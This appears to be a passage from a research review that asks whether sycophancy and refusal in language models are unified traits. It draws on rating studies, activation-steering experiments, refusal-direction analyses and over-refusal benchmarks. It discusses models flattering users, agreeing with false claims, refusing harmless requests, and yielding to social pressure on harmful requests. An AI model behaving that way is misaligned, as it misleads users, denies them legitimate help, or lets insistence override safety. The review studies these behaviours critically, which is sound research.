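where r is the overall correlation, each s is an overall standard deviation, each d is the difference between the groups' averages, and each w is the standard deviation within a group. For agreement and obsequiousness in the second sample, this gives (.89 − .73) / .73, or about .22, compared with an overall correlation of .61. In the third sample, the correlation falls from .49 to about .27.

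Some of the remaining correlation could be a halo effect, since each person gave all their ratings to one chatbot. But noise in the ratings would push the measured correlation of .22 below the true one.

The three factors also relate differently to trust. People trusted chatbots more when the chatbots seemed excited (correlations of .24 and .25) and less when they seemed obsequious (−.26 and −.34). The total score correlates with trust at only −.08 and −.11, which hides this difference. That is a good reason to report the factors separately.

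All of these results are about how people perceive chatbots, and they do not show that models differ along the same dimensions. The 291 people in the second sample read only 16 different conversations in total.

Language models may distinguish the factors less well than people do. Rehani and colleagues had GPT-4, Gemini and Claude rate 838 conversations. On a five-point scale, the models rated the flattering chatbots about two points more excited than the challenging ones, while people rated them only 0.4 points more excited. A study that uses only AI raters could therefore make sycophancy look more like a single trait than it would with human raters.

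This is a concern for Keough's audit, in which Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview was the main judge of 8,830 responses from eight versions of Gemini, including its own. Its sycophancy scores correlated at .40 with its scores for untruthfulness and at .36 with its scores for compliance with the user's request. Keough concludes that these failures cluster. But these correlations are between sycophancy and other failures, so they can't show whether two kinds of sycophancy, agreement and flattery, go together.

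The correlations are also weak evidence of clustering. The judge gave all three scores in the same step, and 94 percent of the untruthfulness scores were at the lowest possible value. On the 73 responses that people also rated, the judge's sycophancy scores correlated only .23 with the human ratings.

Average scores differed greatly between categories of prompts. Without special instructions, the models averaged 3.27 on demands for praise and 1.72 on requests for help with unethical acts. A difference in averages doesn't show that the categories measure separate constructs. Students score higher on easy arithmetic questions than on hard ones, even when both measure the same ability.

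A better test is whether models rank differently from one category to the next. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most sycophantic version overall, scored higher than both Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 3.0 Flash in six of the seven categories. We would expect this from a general tendency, but three related models provide very little evidence for one.

In the audit, Keough also tested a system prompt that told the models to challenge false premises and to value accuracy above "social cohesion". With this prompt, the average for demands for praise fell from 3.27 to 1.28. The drop might mean that resistance to false claims and resistance to flattery are linked, or the instruction about social cohesion may have discouraged flattery directly.

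### Separate directions for agreement and praise

*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) makes the most direct argument for a split. The study compared sycophantic agreement, in which a model repeats a user's false claim, with sycophantic praise, such as "You are brilliant", and with genuine agreement, in which the model repeats a true claim. It used only questions that the model reliably answered correctly when the user expressed no opinion, so that ignorance would not be mistaken for deference.

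The researchers calculated a direction for each behavior from the difference between average activations, using nine sets of arithmetic and factual questions. In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement had a cosine similarity of about .99, which fell to about .07 by layer 25. The praise direction's similarity to each of them stayed below .20 across the layers. Four other models showed the same pattern.

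They then added each direction to the activations of three models, or subtracted it in the case of genuine agreement. The table shows the average change in the targeted behavior, followed by the largest change in either of the other two, in percentage points:

| Model | Sycophantic agreement | Genuine agreement | Praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 16.63 / 1.02 | 8.67 / 0.40 | 9.34 / 0.42 |
| Qwen3-4B | 10.40 / 1.51 | 4.13 / 0.24 | 3.86 / 0.00 |
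| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.09 / 0.55 | 7.55 / 2.20 | 38.75 / 7.89 |

The two kinds of agreement seem to show a double dissociation, but floor and ceiling effects could also produce this pattern. Before steering, the models agreed with nearly all true claims and almost no false ones. Adding a general agreement direction would therefore raise sycophantic agreement and leave genuine agreement near its maximum. Subtracting it would lower genuine agreement and leave sycophantic agreement near zero.

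The change in cosine similarity has a similar alternative explanation. Suppose that a model represents agreement with a direction a and the truth of the claim with a direction t, and that these are at right angles. Sycophantic agreement then corresponds to a − t and genuine agreement to a + t. The cosine similarity between them is

(|a|² − |t|²) / (|a|² + |t|²)

The similarity is .99 if t is 7 percent as long as a, and .07 if t is 93 percent as long. So the fall from .99 to .07 may only mean that the model represents the truth of the claim more strongly in later layers, while both kinds of agreement still share the direction a.

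A harder test provides better evidence, because neither behavior was at its limit. On questions about common misconceptions, Qwen3-30B agreed with a false claim in 49.8 percent of its answers and with a true claim in 6.2 percent. Subtracting the direction for sycophantic agreement lowered sycophantic agreement by 4.5 points and genuine agreement by 0.2. Adding the direction for genuine agreement raised genuine agreement by 2.9 points and sycophantic agreement by 0.9.

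These effects are small, but they suggest that sycophantic agreement is more than a general readiness to agree. Genuine agreement isn't sycophantic, so separating it from sycophantic agreement doesn't split sycophancy. The case for splitting sycophancy depends on the comparison between sycophantic agreement and praise.

Vennemeyer and colleagues created their examples of praise by adding sentences to responses, and they varied praise independently of whether the user's claim was correct. This design separates the two features but removes any natural tendency for a model to flatter and agree in the same reply. Praise and agreement also differ in wording, which could be enough to give them separate directions, just as the same method would probably find separate directions for agreeing with the user and mentioning the weather.

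To guard against superficial effects of wording, the researchers varied the vocabulary and sentence structure of the praise and included neutral remarks such as "perfectly adequate" for comparison. This makes it more likely that the direction represents praise in general and not a few particular words. But it may represent praise without representing an attempt to please the user.

The researchers also measured the two behaviors differently. They scored agreement from the model's answers to factual questions. For praise, they had the model complete the phrase "you are" with an adjective, and a classifier judged whether the result was positive, neutral or negative. Steering might raise the praise score by making the model's language more positive, without making it more likely to flatter someone in conversation. A fairer test would measure both behaviors in the same open-ended conversations.

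The praise direction changed neither kind of agreement by more than 0.2 points on the questions about misconceptions. However, the direction came from a different dataset, and these questions included no examples of praise to check that it worked. Vennemeyer and colleagues acknowledge that their strongest evidence from realistic settings is about agreement, and that a realistic benchmark for praise would be a better test.

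The separation was also less clear in Llama than in the two Qwen models. Steering toward praise changed the more affected kind of agreement by 7.89 points on average, about as much as steering either kind of agreement directly. It still changed praise almost five times as much, so the result supports only partial separation.

### Three modes or three prompts?

Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, divide sycophancy by the motives a person might have for it: warmth, a desire for approval, and fear of conflict. They tested Gemma-2-9B on 948 situations involving social pressure, such as a manager asking an employee to approve misleading results. In each situation, the model played a persona with one of these motives or a neutral persona.

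From layer 14 onward, a simple classifier could identify the three modes from the model's activations with perfect accuracy. The responses were harder to tell apart. A language model that read only the responses identified the correct persona 57.8 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing among the five options. Jain and colleagues conclude that similar behavior can come from distinct internal modes.

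But each mode had its own system prompt. The warm persona's prompt mentioned "social harmony", for example, while the conflict-avoidant persona's mentioned "social backlash". The classifier may simply have detected which prompt the model was given. Personas unrelated to sycophancy, such as a sailor and a gardener, might be equally easy to distinguish.

Jain and colleagues anticipated this objection and wrote 80 scenarios without personas, 20 for each mode and 20 neutral ones. A new classifier distinguished the three modes with 96.7 percent accuracy at layer 18. However, the situations in these prompts also differed by mode. The warm scenarios involved a vulnerable person seeking reassurance, the approval scenarios offered a social reward such as a promotion, and the conflict scenarios involved someone hostile. The classifier could have learned to recognize these situations without detecting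 different ways of giving in.

They also tested whether a classifier trained on the personas would work on the scenarios without personas. At layer 22, it was right 45 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for guessing. After they standardized the two sets of activations separately, its accuracy rose to 81.7 percent.

That is the study's best evidence for distinct modes, because the exact wording of the persona prompts can't explain it, though a similarity in meaning still could. For example, a persona who fears a backlash and a scene with an angry colleague are both about conflict, whether or not the model gives in. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that the separation may reflect regularities in the text, and they have not yet tested whether steering can turn one mode into another.

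Their results also suggest that the three modes have something in common. Compared with the neutral persona, all three shifted average activations in similar directions, with cosine similarities of .63 to .87 at layer 18. They also relied on many of the same attention heads, which are components that carry information between parts of a text. Of the 96 heads tested, 26 mattered especially for the warm mode, and none mattered especially for either of the other two.

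This resembles a general tendency with specific branches, but the prompts could also explain the shared part. The prompts for all three personas tell the model to adjust its position for social reasons, while the neutral persona's prompt tells it to be honest and keep its own perspective. The study also used only one model, so it can't show that the pattern holds across model families.

### Do separate directions mean separate constructs?

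Earlier researchers had used a single direction to increase or reduce sycophancy in general, but this could work even if agreement and praise have separate sources. Vennemeyer and colleagues argue that a direction calculated from a mixture of behaviors overlaps with the direction for each one. If agreement and praise have directions of equal length at right angles, their average has a cosine similarity of .71 with both, so adding that average can increase both behaviors.

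This is a good reply, but separate directions don't rule out a common source either. A person who wants to please may both agree with someone and compliment them, and we could still persuade that person to do only one. Similarly, one tendency might influence agreement and praise through different directions. Steering along either direction would then change one behavior without changing the tendency behind both.

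Vennemeyer and colleagues claim only to have rejected a "fully monolithic account" of sycophancy. Their results are evidence against the idea that agreement and praise always rise and fall together, but we can't tell from them whether the two behaviors are separate constructs or branches of a more general tendency.

Training experiments could help decide whether praise and agreement have a common source, since training might change that source. Ye and colleagues cite a study by Lujain Ibrahim and others in which training models to be warm and empathetic also made them substantially more sycophantic. This suggests a link between how a model treats its user as a person and how sycophantic it is. But warmth is not the same as praise, so the result doesn't establish a common source.

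Ye and colleagues also describe a report by Anthropic that training with synthetic data roughly halved sycophancy in relationship advice and reduced it in other domains. This is evidence that the tendency is not limited to one topic. However, one kind of sycophancy could carry over between topics without being linked to other kinds.

GPT-5's score on *ELEPHANT* doesn't establish that sycophancy should be split. OpenAI reported changes intended to reduce sycophancy in the model, yet it remained substantially sycophantic on that benchmark. This would support a split if the training had reduced agreement with false claims and left the behaviors in *ELEPHANT* unchanged. But a high score after training can't show that those behaviors were unchanged, because the score might have been even higher before.

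The evidence therefore doesn't settle whether sycophancy should be split under the eight criteria. The benchmarks don't yet provide a precise corrected correlation across enough independent models, and the steering experiments don't measure agreement and praise by the same methods. The evidence fits both separate constructs and a general tendency with more specific forms.

Ye and colleagues describe an experiment by Steve Rathje and others that provides a better case for reporting separate scores. The experiment separated validating language from one-sided facts. Validation mainly made people enjoy the chatbot more, while one-sided facts mainly made their attitudes more extreme. A developer who wants to avoid making users' attitudes more extreme needs to know how often a model presents one-sided facts, and a total sycophancy score could hide a change in that.

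## Does the published evidence split refusal?

Language models decline requests for at least four reasons. A request may be harmful, like one for bomb-making instructions. It may be beyond the model's abilities, as when a user asks a text-only model to transcribe a recording. It may leave out information the model needs, like "How do I fix it?" with no context. Or the model may treat a harmless request as harmful, such as a question about killing a frozen program.

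In 2024, Andy Arditi and others reported that a single direction in a model's activations controls refusal, but they studied only refusals of harmful requests.

### Eleven directions

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) collected 11 sets of prompts that a model should decline for various reasons. For each set, they calculated a direction from 32 of its prompts and 32 harmless ones. They studied three models and published the full comparison of directions for one, Gemma-2-9B.

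Most of the 11 directions had cosine similarities of about .4 to .6 with one another. A clustering method divided them into seven directions for harm or broken rules and four for lack of capability or missing information. The averages within and between the groups are:

| | Harm (7 sets) | Capability (2 sets) | Missing information (2 sets) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | .71 | | |
| Capability | .42 | .62 | |
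| Missing information | .42 | .64 | .69 |

This resembles the unity and diversity of executive function. If we treat the similarities as correlations, the formula that gave .64 for updating and inhibition also gives .64 for harm and capability, and .60 for harm and missing information. But it gives .98 for capability and missing information, so the directions support two groups of reasons, not three. None of the directions represents mistaken caution. Joad and colleagues call one of the seven harm sets "over-refusal", but a model should refuse the prompts on its refusal side.

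Noise explains almost none of the gap between the groups. Directions from different samples of 32 prompts in the same set had an average similarity of .97 to .99, so correcting for noise raises the similarity of .42 only to about .43. This check overstates stability for hate speech and professional advice, because those sets have only 50 prompts each and any two samples of 32 share at least 14. But the directions for the larger sets were just as stable.

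The source of the prompts is a bigger problem. Five sets come from one dataset, CoCoNot, and only one of those five is about harm. The CoCoNot harm direction had an average similarity of .77 to the harm directions from other datasets and .64 to the other four CoCoNot directions. The harm directions from other datasets averaged only .38 with those four. Directions are therefore more alike when their prompts share a reason for refusal, but also when they share a dataset. Joad and colleagues found that every set covers many subjects, so topic is unlikely to explain the groups, but the datasets may still differ in wording and style.

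Some of the similarity between the groups may be an artifact too. For ten of the sets, the harmless prompts that the researchers subtracted all came from one dataset, WildGuardMix. Any difference between WildGuardMix and the other datasets therefore becomes part of several directions and makes them look more alike. In two harm sets, the harmful and harmless prompts came from the same dataset. The directions for these two had an average similarity of .18 to the four directions for capability and missing information. The average was .48 for the four harm sets from SorryBench, which has no harmless prompts of its own.

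### Matched prompts

Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, reduced these problems by using 213 groups of four prompts, with the same topic and format within each group. One prompt asks about something fictional or unverifiable, another asks for something unsafe, and the other two are their harmless counterparts. In three models and a retrained version of each, the directions for the two kinds of refusal had similarities of .70 to .79.

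Those figures come from the layer where the two directions agreed most, so they overstate how similar the directions are overall. Even so, they suggest that differences between prompts created part of the gap that Joad and colleagues found. The similarity could also be too high because a model may have refused some of the prompts about fictional things as unsafe. Many of these prompts concern sensitive subjects such as surveillance and fraud, and the selection required the models to refuse them, but not to give ignorance as the reason.

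Son and colleagues also report that each direction has a projection of .92 to .95 onto the direction midway between the two, and conclude that the common part is dominant. But this figure follows from the similarity c between the two directions:

projection = √((1 + c) / 2)

As with agreement and praise, even directions at right angles would reach .71, so the high values add no evidence beyond the similarity itself.

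The common direction raises the scores of words such as "sorry" and "regret" and lowers those of "yes" and "sure". Refusals may therefore share the act of declining rather than a reason for it. Hunger and boredom can both send a person to the refrigerator, but they are still different motives. Similarly, separate assessments of harm and of missing knowledge could lead to the same kind of reply. The shared direction would then be a common effect of several causes, not the common cause that a unitary tendency to refuse requires.

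### One control or a blunt measure?

Joad and colleagues also steered the models along each direction. They chose test prompts so that Gemma refused half of them without steering. Steering Gemma along any of the directions raised refusals to at least 92 percent, for both harmful and harmless prompts. They conclude that the directions act as a single control, and that the choice of direction mainly affects how the model refuses.

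At such high rates, however, the directions have little room to differ. They did differ when the steering was weaker. The table shows how often Gemma refused harmless prompts:

| Steering strength | Harm directions | Capability and missing-information directions |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 65% | 39% |
| 60 | 99% | 63% |
| 100 | 100% | 93% |

These differences don't rule out a single control. If a direction affects refusal only through its component along a common refusal direction, a less aligned direction will need more strength to produce the same effect. The result also had an exception in Qwen-7B, where steering along the direction for incomplete requests left both refusal rates near 50 percent.

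The directions may also look alike because of how refusal was measured. "That is illegal" and "I don't understand" both count as refusals, so a yes-or-no score doesn't show whether a model has become more sensitive to harm or less able to understand requests. When a language model classified the reasons given in the replies, the directions had clearly different effects in Gemma. All seven harm directions mostly produced objections about safety. Three of the other four mostly produced statements about what Gemma cannot do, and the fourth, for incomplete requests, mostly produced replies that the request was unclear.

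The pattern was weaker in the other models. In Llama-3-8B, two of the four directions for capability and missing information produced safety objections more often than any other kind of reply, though in only 48 percent of cases. All the test prompts in this comparison were harmful requests, which may have encouraged such objections whatever the direction.

In another test, an intervention reduced refusals of harmful requests much more than other kinds of refusal in Gemma. It was less selective in Llama, so the evidence for separate mechanisms depends partly on the model.

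### A shared core of features

To find out why different directions have similar effects, Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's activations into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time. For each prompt set, they listed the 1,000 features that were most often more active for refused prompts than for answered ones. In each of three layers, between 878 and 893 features appeared on all 11 lists. Other features appeared on only a few lists. The researchers interpret this as a shared core with additions for particular styles and subjects, much like a general factor with specific factors.

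The size of the core is hard to interpret. Because few features are active at once, a list of 1,000 probably includes many that hardly distinguish refused prompts from answered ones, and these same features could appear in all 11 lists. Comparing the lists with lists based on something unrelated to refusal would show how much overlap to expect anyway.

Even a truly shared feature may not have a single meaning. One feature seemed to represent requests for harmful public messages in the combined data, but requests for unsupported media formats in the prompts about capability. It might simply respond to requests to produce something.

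### What training one kind of refusal does to another

Training gives more direct evidence of a link. Before choosing models for their main analysis, Son and colleagues trained some versions to decline questions they could not answer, and others to refuse unsafe requests while still answering harmless ones that look unsafe. The table shows the change in refusal rates, in percentage points:

| Model | Training | Harmful requests | Trivia questions | Harmless requests that look unsafe |
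|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Knowledge | +10 | +23 | +33 |
| Llama-3-8B | Safety | +43 | +15 | −14 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Knowledge | +12 | +21 | +20 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Safety | +42 | +15 | −15 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Knowledge | +13 | +25 | −14 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Safety | +13 | +30 | −3 |

Training either kind of refusal raised the other in all three models. A common source would explain this, but so would a simpler tendency to decline more often. After safety training, Llama answered 48.5 percent of the trivia questions correctly, down from 63 percent, so some of its new refusals probably replaced correct answers.

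Safety training reduced mistaken refusals in every model while it increased refusals of harmful requests. Training can therefore move the two in opposite directions, even if both depend partly on a general readiness to refuse.

### Justified and mistaken refusals across models

In *OR-Bench*, Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) tested 32 models from eight families on 600 harmful prompts and about 1,000 harmless prompts that models tend to refuse. Models that refused more of the harmful prompts also tended to refuse more of the harmless ones (rank correlation .89), so the two kinds of refusal hardly look like separate tendencies.

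The 95% interval would run from about .78 to .95 if the 32 models were independent, and from about .50 to .98 if each model family counted as one observation. Cui and colleagues report no reliabilities, though the models' ranking on harmful prompts was almost identical on another benchmark (.99). The models date from 2023 and 2024, and training since then may have weakened the relationship.

Mistaken refusals were consistent across subjects too. Across the 32 models, the published rates of mistaken refusal for privacy and for sexual topics correlate at about .92. There are exceptions, such as Claude 3 Opus, which refused 90 percent of the harmless prompts about privacy but only 39 percent of those about sexual topics.

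Mistaken and justified refusals look much less alike inside a single model. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) calculated a direction for each in Llama-3.1-8B and found a similarity of .41 between the two. The direction for mistaken refusals also varied with the task, such as translating a sensitive sentence or judging its sentiment. The researchers concede that surface differences between the prompts may explain why the two kinds of refusal were so easy to tell apart in early layers.

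Joad and colleagues found a similarity of only about .10 between the two directions in Gemma. It is this low partly because harmful and harmless prompts differ. When they compared refused with answered prompts separately within each group, the similarity was .28. Noise is not the main reason for the low similarity, since repeated estimates of each direction agreed well.

The results across models and inside them are compatible because they have different units of analysis. Suppose that each model refuses any prompt that seems suspicious enough. Models with a lower threshold will refuse more prompts, both harmful and harmless, which produces a strong correlation across models. But inside each model, a violent word in a translation exercise and a real request for help with violence could still raise suspicion in different ways.

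We found no comparable correlations across models, with or without reliabilities, for refusals due to lack of capability or missing information. We therefore can't decide under the eight criteria whether these refusals belong to the same tendency as refusals of harmful requests. The direction studies can't supply the missing correlations because each covers only a few models.

### Does less sycophancy mean more refusal?

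Sycophancy, the tendency to please the user, may lead a model to comply with harmful requests. If so, reducing it should strengthen refusal. Wang, Zou and Wu (2026) tested this in *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* by training three Qwen3.5 models on a mixture of sycophantic replies and ordinary instructions. In some versions, they added a feature associated with sycophancy to the activations during training, to reduce how much sycophancy the model learned, and removed the feature before testing.

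In the largest model, this lowered the rate of sycophantic replies from 86 to 33 percent, compared with the same training without the feature, but refusals of harmful requests rose only from 80 to 82 percent. In the smallest model, sycophancy fell by 43 points and refusals fell by 7. Randomly chosen features could match or exceed the gains in refusal, so those gains are not good evidence that reducing sycophancy increases refusal.

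Wang and colleagues then added social pressure to the harmful requests, for example by praising the model or saying that a refusal would feel like a betrayal. The results below come from versions trained with more of the feature than those for the largest and smallest models above:

| Model | Request | Before training | Sycophancy training | Same training with the feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | Direct | 42% | 42% | 76% |
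| 2B | With pressure | 65% | 57% | 75% |
| 9B | Direct | 87% | 78% | 77% |
| 9B | With pressure | 91% | 66% | 80% |
| 35B | Direct | 89% | 80% | 86% |
| 35B | With pressure | 92% | 64% | 91% |

All three models refused more often under pressure with the feature than after ordinary sycophancy training, but the researchers report no comparison with random features for this test. The seven kinds of situation they used to find the feature also included harmful requests, so it may partly represent compliance with such requests as well as sycophancy.

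The effect of ordinary sycophancy training doesn't depend on that feature. In the two larger models, this training lowered refusals by 8 to 9 points for direct requests and by 25 to 28 points for requests with pressure. This suggests that recognizing a harmful request and resisting a user who insists on it are partly different abilities, and a test that uses only direct requests would miss most of the damage.
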